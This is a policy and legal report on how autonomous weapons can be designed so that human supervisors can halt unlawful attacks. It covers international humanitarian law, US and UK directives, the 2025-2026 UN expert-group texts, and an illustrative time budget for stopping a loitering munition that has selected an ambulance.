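# Designing Autonomous Weapons So That Human Supervisors Can Stop Unlawful Attacks

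## What autonomous weapons do and what their supervisors are for

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Whether it is sent out or left standing guard, its sensors and software determine what it attacks and when. Armed forces usually assign a supervisor, who watches the weapon while it operates and has the power to stop it. The supervisor works under a commander, who orders or authorises the weapon's use. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds both of them.

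### The definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon carries sensors that measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, for example. It also holds a target profile, a general description of what it is meant to attack, such as the outline, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. When the sensor readings match the profile, the weapon applies force. This does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines that explode under a certain weight as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition excludes drones that fly themselves to a target a person has chosen, and software that only advises people on what to attack.

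The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the military uses of these weapons to the same feature. People decide to use force further in advance, so the weapon can work without communications and react faster than a person. Both advantages make a supervisor's work harder, because an order to stop cannot reach the weapon over a jammed radio link, and the supervisor has little time to give one when the weapon reacts so quickly.

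On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a common description of these weapons by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating the system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds this wording looser than it appears. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", which tied the description to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same. But in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may spot the target, another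 confirm it and another fire, and these roles may shift with the circumstances, so nobody can say in advance exactly what makes up the weapon. This matters to a supervisor because an order to stop has to reach whichever part is about to fire.

Boulanin and colleagues call the word "lethal" superfluous because lethality depends on how people use a weapon, and because a strike can do harm without killing anyone.

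### From detection to impact

An engagement is one attack on one target. It begins when the weapon selects the target, after detection and identification, and ends when the attack takes effect.

| Step | What happens | Where a human can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up an object | Beforehand, by limiting the area and the hours in which the weapon searches |
| Identify | Software compares the object with the target profile | By checking the object against other sources of information |
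| Select | Software settles on this object as the one to attack | By approving or rejecting the choice |
| Fire or commit | The gun fires, or the munition begins its final dive | By ordering a halt, if the weapon can still obey one |
| Effect | The bullets or the warhead strike | Too late for this target; a halt can only prevent the next engagement |

How late a supervisor can stop an attack depends on the weapon. Nobody can call back a burst from a machine gun. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, and it may be able to break off partway down. Each engagement therefore has a last abort point, the latest moment at which a stop command can reach the weapon and still prevent the harm.

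The largest human decision comes at activation, before any of these steps. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC places the start at activation, arguing that IHL leaves legal judgements to people, who can make them only before such a weapon starts selecting targets. On that reading, the commander must establish beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A supervisor is there in case that judgement was wrong or has gone out of date, and does not replace it.

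### Five levels of human control

Armed forces can divide the work between person and machine in several ways. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
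3. A program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages the target while a human supervises, with the power to override it and abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

The supervisor's problem arises mainly at level 4, where the weapon fires unless a human objects (veto mode), but also at level 3, where the weapon holds fire until a human agrees (approval mode). Strictly speaking, a weapon that waits for approval is not operating autonomously, but the person who approves judges much the same evidence as a supervisor with a veto, often with as little time. At levels 1 and 2 a person has chosen the target, and at level 5 nobody is assigned to stop an attack.

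Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the rule and allow levels 3 and 4, which give humans less control, only as exceptions that states agree on. They would accept level 4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, and would rule out level 5.

Their examples at level 4 are the American Phalanx gun, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which all defend against incoming shells or missiles. A landmine is at level 5. Israel's Harpy NG is a loitering munition that can search for targets over long periods. The two authors treat that ability as a reason for more human control, because the conditions that justified activating the weapon may change while it is still in the air. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* discusses the Maven Smart System, software that links American operators to sensor feeds and algorithms, alongside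 autonomous weapons. As long as people choose each target from what the software shows them, it belongs at level 2 and is not an autonomous weapon.

Placing a new system can be harder. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Corps selected Bullfrog, an AI-guided machine-gun turret, to shoot down drones from its light air defence vehicles. According to TechSpot, the turret detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, but an operator approves each shot, which makes it level 3. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the turret fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", the usual phrase for level 4. The two accounts may describe different settings of the same machine, or one may be imprecise. Either way, a reviewer has to ask how the unit will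 set the weapon. The answer matters because the turret fires quickly. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, gives the maker's figure of 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so an objection that comes two seconds late comes after about 28 rounds.

### What the supervisor adds

Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control over weapons three purposes. It is meant to act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. It also allows someone to be held responsible when a weapon's use breaks the law, and it ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. For a supervisor in veto mode, the fail-safe comes first because the other two purposes depend on it. A supervisor who could not have prevented a strike has not decided anything and can hardly answer for it.

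Whether IHL requires a human supervisor at all is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues set out two readings. If IHL regulates only effects, armed forces may combine people and machines as they please provided the results are lawful, and a supervisor is useful only for preventing unlawful strikes. If IHL also requires human beings to make certain judgements themselves, even a machine whose attacks were all lawful would not be enough. Those who want a supervisor also disagree about how much power to give one. A survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, which JURIST quotes, found proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times".

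The ICRC reports that a human operator watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, many are fixed in place, and they usually target missiles, radars and warships. Experience so far is a poor guide to how well supervisors can protect people, because they have had few protected people to look out for. The ICRC sees military interest moving towards swarms, a broader range of targets and offensive loitering munitions. In such uses, the supervisor may be the last protection for someone who has strayed into the area.

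### The rules a supervisor watches for

The most basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and only for as long as that lasts. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to purely civilian use by the time of the strike. A commander would breach the rule by activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC classes that as an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon performs well elsewhere.

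A strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a single empty armoured vehicle is a lawful target, but destroying it beside a full apartment block would break the rule if dozens of civilians were likely to die. The expected harm and the military advantage both depend on the time and place of the strike, which is a problem if the weapon's user doesn't know in advance when or where it will strike.

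Precautions are the practical steps that the other two rules depend on. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander can breach this duty by sending a loitering munition that the supervisor can't call off into an area where civilians may appear, when an equally effective one that can be called off is available. The ICRC holds that the law may sometimes require the weapon that allows rapid intervention.

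IHL also protects soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering, so a lawful target can become an unlawful one within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look like one about to shoulder a weapon. If the autonomous weapon then fires, it kills someone the law protects. Countries do not agree on a single sign of surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. For such reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A weapon bought for use against objects may raise the same problem. TechSpot noted footage from Bullfrog's maker in which the turret switches from targets in the air to targets on the ground. Even when a weapon attacks only vehicles, a crew may climb out with their hands up.

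### How a strike goes wrong

Unlawful strikes have different causes, which can look alike on a supervisor's screen and call for different responses.

Sometimes the weapon malfunctions. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons listed software errors, degraded communications, enemy cyber attacks and failures in the interaction between human and machine among the causes, as FAS reported at the time. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that systems built with machine learning are prone to strange mistakes that a human operator would easily detect. A supervisor can help most with malfunctions, provided they can see the target and not just the software's label for it. The remedy is to stop the faulty weapon, and probably any others running the same software.

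In other cases the weapon works as its designers intended, but circumstances have changed since activation. For example, the soldiers have left the bus, or a family has driven into a valley that was empty. Because the weapon is not malfunctioning, no fault warning appears, and the supervisor will notice the change only with new information from outside the weapon. The ICRC points out that such changes become more likely as the area gets larger and the operation gets longer.

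The order may also have been unlawful from the start, as when a commander sends a weapon to find and attack trucks on a road where refugees are travelling in similar trucks. Stopping one engagement then does little good, since the next truck will trigger another. The supervisor has to halt the whole operation against the wishes of the person who ordered it, which requires authority more than information.

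### An ambulance in the search area

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends four loitering munitions against enemy armoured vehicles in an area 5 km by 5 km. One supervisor watches all four and must keep track of the whole area. The munitions operate in veto mode, meaning that each one searches, compares what it finds with a target profile for armoured vehicles, selects a target and dives on it unless the supervisor sends a stop command.

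This is a fairly cautious mission for autonomous weapons. Armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets of that kind, and considers the risk of hitting a civilian object significantly lower with them than with other targets. Then one of the four munitions selects an ambulance. The ambulance fits the target profile because it is a heavy, box-shaped vehicle with a hot engine, moving at about the speed of a troop carrier. It is carrying wounded people to hospital, and IHL protects the vehicle, the crew and the patients.

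Any of the three causes could explain why the munition selected the ambulance. A sensor may have failed, the ambulance may have driven into the area after activation to collect casualties from an earlier strike, or the commander may have known that ambulances were using the road and launched the munitions anyway. The supervisor does not know which. The munition has not yet begun its dive, and three others are still searching.

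## What the law and current rules require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that mainly governs wars between states, lists the precautions that attackers must take. Under paragraph 2(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the law specially protects the target, that the target has no military character, or that the attack would probably do excessive harm to civilians. Ambulances have special protection, so the duty covers the strike in the ambulance case. How the duty applies in practice depends on who has it, what that person can see and whether the munition can still be stopped.

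### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(a), on planning, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the paragraph on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol applies that duty mainly to the people who carry out the attack, who are often the last to see the target, but also to planners and commanders. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under that interpretation, the duty falls on the commander rather than on a supervisor who needs the commander's permission to halt a munition. An armed force therefore determines who has the duty when it assigns the authority and the controls for stopping an attack, and it may leave nobody with the duty.

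The Protocol does not define "apparent". In ordinary usage, a fact is apparent when the available information makes it plain, which requires more than a vague worry but less than certainty. In the Galić case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to excessive civilian harm. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. By that standard, a supervisor who overlooks a large red cross in a clear picture cannot plead ignorance, but one who sees only the label "armoured vehicle" probably can.

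How much effort the duty demands depends on what is feasible. States have defined feasible precautions, in the CCW's amended protocol on mines and elsewhere, as those that are practicable or practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances. A supervisor who is under fire and has four seconds and poor information has to do less than one who has four minutes in a quiet command post. But the circumstances also include the equipment that the armed force chose years earlier.

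Several military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined the Protocol. They may still owe the duty under customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL lists a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack as Rule 19, and applies it to civil wars as well. In the Kupreškić judgment of 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal treated Article 57 as customary and observed that no state appeared to contest it. US government lawyers criticised the methods of the ICRC's study in 2006. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the expert group's talks in September 2026, the Turkish delegate said that Türkiye accepted the group's text without acknowledging that the text reflected settled custom. This reservation applied to the text as a whole and did not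 single out the duty to cancel attacks.

The dispute over when an attack begins also affects how long Article 57(2)(b) applies. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the people in charge must be ready to cancel it for as long as the munitions are searching, which may be hours. If it begins only when the weapon engages a target, the article applies for perhaps a few seconds, and everything earlier counts as planning.

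### Whether the duty reaches back to design

The duty to stop an attack under Article 57(2)(b) arguably implies a duty to build weapons that people can stop. The article requires an attack to be stopped only if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful, and a supervisor whose screen shows only a dot on a map cannot see that. Read in isolation, the article would therefore give armed forces a reason to keep supervisors ignorant, since the less they saw, the fewer attacks they would have to stop. But states must interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose, which for Article 57 is to spare civilians. The neighbouring paragraphs also support the broader duty, because they require constant care in addition to imposing duties on verifying targets and choosing weapons. A state that could have fitted a camera and a radio link at modest cost, but left them out, has hardly done everything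 feasible.

Armed forces have always used weapons that they cannot call back after firing, whatever the crew then learns. These include artillery shells, ordinary torpedoes and many missiles. States do not consider such weapons unlawful just because they cannot be called back. They treat the duty to cancel an attack as applying only while it can still be cancelled.

States have written specific rules when they wanted weapons to make themselves harmless. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. The law can evidently regulate how a weapon stops, but states would have needed these rules less if the general duty of precaution already did so.

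A person chooses a shell's target shortly before firing, so the only thing they can't know is what changes while the shell is in flight. A loitering munition selects its target after launch, so no person has judged whether the particular vehicle it attacks is a lawful target. Sea mines and some homing torpedoes also find their own targets, and navies can use them lawfully where they have good grounds to expect only enemy warships. A weapon that cannot be stopped after launch is therefore acceptable if the commander can establish beforehand that whatever it hits will be a lawful target.

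A commander may be able to keep an attack lawful without a supervisor if the weapon operates in a sealed area for a short time. In an area with roads and villages, the commander may be counting on the supervisor to catch mistakes, which makes the supervisor one of the precautions. Article 57(2)(b) does not by itself oblige a state to make every autonomous weapon stoppable. A narrower duty is much harder to avoid: an armed force that relies on a supervisor to keep an attack lawful must give that person usable information about the attack, a working stop command and enough time to act.

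### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review gives lawyers a chance to raise legal problems before anyone buys the weapon. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure, and states need not publish the results. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

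A weapons review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, while Article 57 covers a particular attack. Reviewers can therefore approve a munition that a commander later misuses. But if their approval depends on a person being able to stop the munition, they are in effect approving the munition, the supervisor's screen, the radio link and the operating procedure together, and they need evidence that all of these work. They should also write the condition into the approval, for example by permitting veto mode only while the link is working, or only with a set number of munitions for each supervisor.

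It is unclear how much equipment the review should cover. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that, under the UN group's loose new description of autonomous weapons, a sensor or computer that is not itself a weapon may need review because it might feed data into a targeting cycle. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this. A wide review would help supervisors, because the network that sends data to the weapon may also carry their view of the situation and their stop commands.

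### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It is internal policy that the department can change without a treaty or an act of Congress, so a contractor should confirm that the 2023 text is still in force before copying its paragraph numbers into a specification. Its general standard, in paragraph 1.2.a, is that a weapon's design must let both the commander and the operator apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

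Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) requires the weapon to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. For example, if a target drives out of the search area, the munition must break off the attack or obtain that input. An ambulance inside the area would trigger this requirement only if the commander had set another constraint whose breach the munition could detect.

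Paragraph 1.2.a(3) sets requirements for the interface so that operators can make informed and appropriate decisions. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. In veto mode, the display should show unmistakably that the munition will dive unless someone objects. The interface must also give transparent feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.

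These requirements leave two gaps. The required status feedback covers the weapon but not its target, so a display that correctly reported "searching", "target selected" and "diving" would satisfy that clause without showing the ambulance. A reviewer who wants a picture of the target has to argue that it is needed for informed decisions, which are the stated aim. The paragraph also requires a clear deactivation procedure but sets no time limit for the weapon to respond.

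The principle that AI must be "governable", in paragraph 1.2.f(5), is the directive's clearest requirement for a stop function after launch. The department must design AI capabilities to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The glossary defines an unintended engagement broadly, as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition covers a strike on the ambulance if a sensor failed or the traffic changed after launch. It fits poorly if the commander knew that ambulances were using the road and accepted the result, and a stop function that responds only to malfunctions would not prevent that attack.

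The directive's glossary comes closest to setting a time limit. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not require programmes to build supervised weapons, because its definition of autonomous weapons includes those without a supervisor. But supervision can make approval easier. Most autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against objects such as missiles in a sudden or massed attack. Bullfrog, the machine-gun turret, would probably be exempt if it shot down drones attacking its own vehicle while an operator supervised. It would not be exempt if used against people on the ground.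 The four munitions that hunt armoured vehicles would need both approvals.

Before a system is fielded, the officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the interface and have clear procedures for deactivating the system. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The design standards in paragraph 1.2.a still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials do not check whether the system meets them.

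A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Changes to the display or the stop function are not on this list. A separate testing rule requires checks that updates have not degraded "critical safety features", so a programme would be wise to name the stop function as one of them.

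### British policy

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive implements five ethical principles from the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and two of them bear directly on supervisors. The responsibility principle calls for clearly defined means by which people control a system throughout its life. The understanding principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that the system's design explicitly include mechanisms to help them do so.

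That second requirement goes further than the American clause on status feedback, since a targeting system's outputs include its choice of target. The British principles are otherwise more general, and they have no equivalent to the American rule that a weapon must break off an attack when it cannot stay within its limits. They also concern AI, so they do not obviously apply to an autonomous weapon that relies on simple sensors.

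The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters, so the ministry does not require live intervention in every case.

### The UN texts of 2025 and 2026

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed on a draft dated 18 December 2025 that listed measures for keeping people in control. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft also called for understandable human-machine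 interfaces, partly to reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

The "and/or" weakens the clause on deactivation considerably, because a munition that nobody could reach would still comply if it shut itself down after forty minutes. The timer would limit the number of unlawful strikes, but it would not protect an ambulance that the munition selected in the tenth minute. The draft also set no time limit for "timely" deactivation, which would save the ambulance only if it took effect before the last abort point.

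The group adopted its final report in September 2026, after a week in which delegations cut much of the text. According to Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that wants a treaty, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The Korean-language article 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compared the published report with a draft of June 2026 and found many of the same losses. Set against the December draft, the deletions that these two accounts list look like this:

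| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Prohibited | Clause deleted |
| Number of engagements without a human | One of the limits that states should set | Deleted |
| Significant changes to mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Clause deleted |
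| Legal review of significant modifications | Included | Deleted |
| Design and development | Rules apply to both, as well as to use | References deleted |
| Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | Included | Not among the reported deletions |
| Understandable interfaces | Included | Not among the reported deletions |

Deactivation probably remained in the adopted report, perhaps in different wording. It was still in the draft on 1 September, when Bonnie Docherty urged delegations to keep it (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Presenting the adopted report the following week, the chair said that it specified how people exercise control and judgement and set out relevant measures, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is indirect evidence, and the text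 was changing until the end. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood paragraph 36(d), which apparently concerned mission parameters, yet 한겨레21 lists the clause on changing those parameters among the deletions. Anyone citing a UN standard on deactivation should take the wording from the adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

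Explainability and traceability were not in the December draft. Both entered the text during 2026, along with predictability and reliability, but all four were gone by the time the group adopted its report. Delegates from Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that such terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day, 한겨레21 reports. Traceability would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability would mean understanding them, and the weapon's performance, under foreseeable conditions of use. Italy argued that the two properties help to prevent unintended engagements. Designers may still adopt the definitions, but they cannot cite the adopted report as a reason.

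A smaller change of wording directly affects supervisors. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair explained that the revised draft required only that people can understand the weapon, because understanding is difficult to ensure. A thick manual might be enough to meet that requirement for an engineer with a week to read it, but a supervisor has only seconds to decide whether to stop an attack.

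The chair also recorded that whether a system fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function. A turret that can switch between approval mode and veto mode therefore fits the description even if its unit always keeps it in approval mode. Similarly, the American directive requires senior approval for weapons that have both kinds of mode, unless an exemption applies.

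### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November and ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under the compromise described in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. This support was not enough because any single country can block an agreement under the convention's consensus rule, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

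Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, it still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both elements. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, and the meeting was closed, but the other reports agree on the result. For at least two more years, a weapon entering development now will probably have to meet only existing IHL and the rules of its own state.

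### Live intervention or limits set before launch

Much of this drafting concerned whether a person must be able to intervene while the weapon is operating. Some states and organisations want this, while others hold that people can exercise enough control by setting limits before launch. The usual slogan, "meaningful human control", does not resolve the disagreement, because supporters of either view can call their own kind of control meaningful. The British organisation Article 36, which takes its name from the article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase in 2013.

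In 2025, Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control, according to 한겨레21. Human judgement answers legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting one in progress or changing its method or target, so a supervisor who has complete information but no stop command lacks control.

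Since 2021 the ICRC has called for limits on targets, duration and area, together with effective human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. In August 2026 it urged states to keep the draft's detailed measures on human control. Human Rights Watch likewise defended both the operational limits and the ability to deactivate. It also asked that "human" qualify "control" as well as "judgement", but in the adopted phrase, "control and human judgement", it qualifies only "judgement". Portugal and Pakistan feared that readers could take "control" in that phrase to mean something a machine does without human involvement. Under that reading, a self-destruct timer might count as control.

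The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It has argued in the expert group since 2018 that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon, and in November 2026 it favoured voluntary norms. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for compliance with IHL, but that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye holds that references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

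In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher S. Kate Devitt argues for advance control. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide what doctors may do if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would likewise decide what the weapon may do and under which conditions, and sign that decision before the operation. The commander would have time to deliberate, and would remain responsible for actions too fast, or too slow and tedious, for anyone to follow live. The proposal also suits weapons that must work under jamming, since an enemy cannot jam a limit already stored in the weapon.

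The weakness of advance control is that the commander has to foresee what will matter. In the ambulance case, the limits were fairly tight, and the ambulance still qualified as a target. A defender of advance control can answer that the commander set the limits badly and should have excluded the road or shortened the mission. That answer is persuasive for the first few minutes after launch, but it becomes less persuasive as the mission goes on and the commander's information goes out of date.

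In the September talks, Israel's delegate opposed the clause on anticipating a weapon's effects. The delegate argued that unexpected situations are common on the battlefield and that IHL requires only reasonable efforts based on information available before the attack. If battlefields are that unpredictable, a check after launch is more useful. The strongest counterargument is that a supervisor may have too little time or information to use the power to intervene, in which case tighter limits protect civilians better than a nominal veto. Where the limits cannot reliably keep protected people and objects out of the weapon's reach, the commander's two defensible choices under existing law are to provide supervision that works or to use another weapon.

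### From rules to design requirements

| Rule | Who must follow it | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b): cancel or suspend | Parties to Protocol I; other states under custom, according to the ICRC | Show the supervisor enough to recognise a protected target, and let that person halt the attack without asking permission |
| Article 57(2)(a): precautions in choosing weapons | As above | Include recall where it is feasible and civilians may enter the area |
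| Article 36: weapons review | Parties to Protocol I | Test weapon, display, link and supervisor together, and turn the conditions of approval into operating limits |
| Directive 3000.09, 1.2.a(1)(b) | US forces and programmes | Make the weapon break off or ask when it cannot keep within its limits |
| Directive 3000.09, 1.2.a(3) | US forces and programmes | Show what the weapon will do next and what the operator must do, with its current status and a clear way to deactivate it |
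| Directive 3000.09, 1.2.f(5): "governable" | US programmes that use AI | Provide a way to disengage or deactivate the weapon after launch |
| British principles of responsibility and understanding | UK defence programmes that use AI | Specify the means of control for each stage of the weapon's life, and build in explanations of its outputs |
| UN draft of December 2025, on deactivation | Nobody; non-binding draft | Provide timely deactivation by command, and a self-deactivation mechanism as a backup |

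## Working out whether there is time to intervene

A supervisor can stop a munition from hitting an ambulance only if the stop command reaches the munition before its last abort point. A reviewer can check this before anyone buys the weapon by drawing up a time budget, which compares the seconds available before that point with the seconds the supervisor and the radio link need.

### The time budget

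Once the weapon selects a target, five delays follow one another. The weapon's data takes time to reach the supervisor's screen (the downlink delay). The supervisor must notice that something needs attention, assess whether the target is lawful, and then decide and give the order. The order takes time to travel back (the uplink delay). A stop works only if:

downlink + noticing + assessing + deciding + uplink ≤ time to impact − time the weapon needs to abort

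The right-hand side is the last abort point, counted in seconds from selection. Suppose the munition selects the ambulance from 2,000 m away and flies towards it at a steady 40 m/s, so it would hit after 50 s. It needs 3 s to break off and pass clear, which puts the last abort point at 47 s. These figures, like the delays in the table, are illustrative and do not describe a real munition.

| Event | Takes | Time since selection | Distance to ambulance |
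|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the screen | 2 s | 2 s | 1,920 m |
| Supervisor notices the alert | 10 s | 12 s | 1,520 m |
| Supervisor assesses the target | 15 s | 27 s | 920 m |
| Supervisor decides and gives the order | 5 s | 32 s | 720 m |
| Stop command reaches the munition | 2 s | 34 s | 640 m |
| Last abort point | – | 47 s | 120 m |
| Impact | – | 50 s | 0 m |

The stop works with 13 s to spare, but a small delay can use that up. If the picture is blurred and the assessment takes 30 s instead of 15 s, the total rises to 49 s and the stop comes too late to save the ambulance. The same happens if the supervisor is looking elsewhere and takes 24 s to notice the alert. A designer who enters average times will therefore approve a system that fails whenever the supervisor is rather slow. The designer should instead enter the slow times that a trained person still produces fairly often.

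The same calculation gives the minimum distance at which the supervisor can still stop an attack. The supervisor and the link need 34 s and the abort takes another 3 s, and in those 37 s the munition flies 1,480 m. If it selects a vehicle from closer than that, the supervisor cannot stop the attack in time, even with nothing else to do. In hilly or wooded country, where the munition's sensors may not detect a vehicle until it is 1,000 m away, this supervisor would have too little time to use the veto.

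Suppose a second munition selects a real troop carrier at the same moment, and the supervisor first spends 20 s assessing the troop carrier and deciding what to do about it. The stop command for the ambulance then arrives after 54 s, 7 s after the last abort point and 4 s after the impact. If all four munitions raised alerts together, the supervisor's answers would reach them after 34, 54, 74 and 94 s, so only the first would arrive in time.

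### The last abort point of different weapons

A gun's last abort point for each bullet is the moment the bullet leaves the barrel. Bullets that average 700 m/s take about 1.4 s to travel 1,000 m, so a turret firing 14 rounds a second at that range has about 20 in the air when it stops firing. To prevent all harm, the supervisor must object before the first shot.

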